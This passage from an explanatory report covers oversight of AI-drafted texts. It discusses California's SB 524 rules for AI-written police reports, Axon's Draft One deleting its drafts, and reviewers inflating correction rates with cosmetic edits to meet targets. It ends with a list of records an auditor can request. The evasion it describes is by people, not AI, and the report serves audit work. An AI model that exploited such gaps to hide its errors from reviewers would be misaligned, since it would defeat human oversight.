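Some rules focus on preserving the record. California's law on police reports written with AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. Each report must name the AI program and state that AI helped write it. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are correct. For as long as the police agency keeps the report, it must also keep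 the first AI draft and a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on.

Every AI-assisted report carries the same signature, so an auditor can't use signatures to find out which officers read carefully. The saved draft is more useful because the auditor can compare it with the signed report. But the comparison can mislead. If an officer discards the first draft and signs the second unchanged, the first draft will differ from the report as though the officer had edited it. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by LegiPlex, would have required agencies to keep every draft.

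The law followed a dispute about Draft One, Axon's report-writing tool. EFF, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that the tool didn't save its drafts, so the original was gone once the officer copied the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager said the company chose this design to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared the tool to a word processor, saying nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a word processor records one person's thinking, while a Draft One report combines an officer's words with text from a company's software.

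Axon's customers may reasonably have worried that a defence lawyer would use an AI mistake to discredit an officer who had corrected it. The law partly addresses this by not treating a draft as the officer's statement. But for assessing oversight, EFF has the better argument, because nobody can count the corrections without the draft.

According to Axon's user guide, administrators can generate an audit log showing when someone has used Draft One. But EFF found that these logs recorded only actions such as requesting a draft or signing the disclosure, not what the officer changed. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they couldn't list the reports written with the tool. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 in about four months, because its reports included a disclosure staff could search for. California's required statement should make such searches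 possible there too.

Before the law passed, EFF argued that Draft One, as it then worked, couldn't comply. The law makes the police agency responsible for keeping the draft, so an agency whose software deletes drafts must save them some other way or stop using the software. Independent researchers may still be unable to calculate correction rates, because California exempts police narratives from public disclosure, as EFF notes in its guide to requesting records.

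### When the correction rate becomes a target

iCentric, a technology supplier, writes that auditors and regulators are increasingly equipped to examine how often reviewers override an AI. An organisation that expects such an inspection may be tempted to set a minimum.

Suppose the careless office tells its reviewers to correct at least 10% of drafts. They can comply by spending a few seconds on each of another 280 letters, changing a greeting or swapping in a synonym. The correction rate rises from 3% to 10%, but the office still sends out 1,080 letters with errors. In the careful office, only 3.75% of drafts are wrong, so even if its reviewers caught every error, they would have to make 250 needless edits a month to reach 10%.

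These cosmetic edits also make the log useless for estimating errors. An evaluator who applied the affine correction with the careless office's old rates (c = 0.10 and n = 0) would estimate that every draft was wrong.

A maximum correction rate causes the opposite problem. A manager may want a low rate to show that the AI saves time, or a supplier may promise one to its customers. Reviewers then have a reason to let errors through. They may also discard a bad draft and start from a blank page, which some software doesn't count as a correction.

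Auditors can look for signs of cosmetic editing, such as many reviewers finishing just above the minimum or a sudden increase in one-word changes after the target was announced. The catch rate for planted errors is harder to fake because a reviewer has to find the error. But reviewers could raise it by changing anything that looks slightly suspicious, so an organisation that sets a target for catches should also watch the needless-edit rate.

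### What correction logs are good for

A log can be valuable evidence even if nobody knows the catch rate, because it can show who wrote what after an incident. EFF gives the example of a police report saying that someone made a threatening gesture. If the agency has kept the draft, a court can check whether the officer or the AI wrote that sentence. Draft One processed only the audio, so a gesture in its draft would have been a guess unless someone had mentioned it aloud.

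Logs can also show a change in one reviewer's behaviour. Suppose ten clinicians receive random shares of the same model's drafts, and each usually corrects about 24 of 400 drafts a month. If one clinician's corrections fall to four while the others' stay the same, chance and easier drafts are very unlikely explanations. The clinician may be overworked or have stopped reading. But they may also have stopped making needless edits, much as the English mammogram readers recalled fewer women without missing more cancers. A manager should therefore check some of that clinician's accepted drafts before drawing any conclusion.

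Corrections also show where people disagree with an AI, as with the plans that Claude Code's users often reject. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises organisations to monitor what happens when people challenge an automated decision and a human reviews it. If reviewers often change the outcome, the system may be faulty. These reviewers are probably less likely to be inattentive, because the complaint gives them a reason to look for an error.

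### What an auditor should request

An auditor who receives a correction rate could also ask for:

- The number of drafts behind the rate, the rule for counting a correction, and the number of drafts that the software withheld or approved automatically.
- The catch rate and the needless-edit rate for the current model, with the number of test drafts and the types of error they contained.
- The results of an expert check on a random sample of accepted drafts.
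- The share of corrections that changed a fact, a recommendation or a decision, with the reviewers' reasons where the log has them.
- Separate rates for each reviewer, each month and each type of AI recommendation, such as accepting or rejecting a job candidate.
- Each reviewer's caseload and working time. At 240 words a minute, someone who approved 400 drafts of 300 words in a day would have needed over eight hours just to read them.
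- The source material that reviewers could see, and any penalty or extra work they faced if they rejected a draft.
- Targets, bonuses and contract terms that depend on the correction rate.
- Complaints and reversals after approval, counted over the same period for every draft.
- The original drafts and final texts for cases that the auditor chooses, including any drafts the reviewer discarded.

Many organisations won't have all of this. An auditor with little time could pick 50 accepted drafts at random and have an expert check them. About 14 of the 50 would contain an error in the careless office, and probably none would in the careful one. To test whether reviewers catch rare, serious errors, the auditor should ask the organisation to plant some in drafts.
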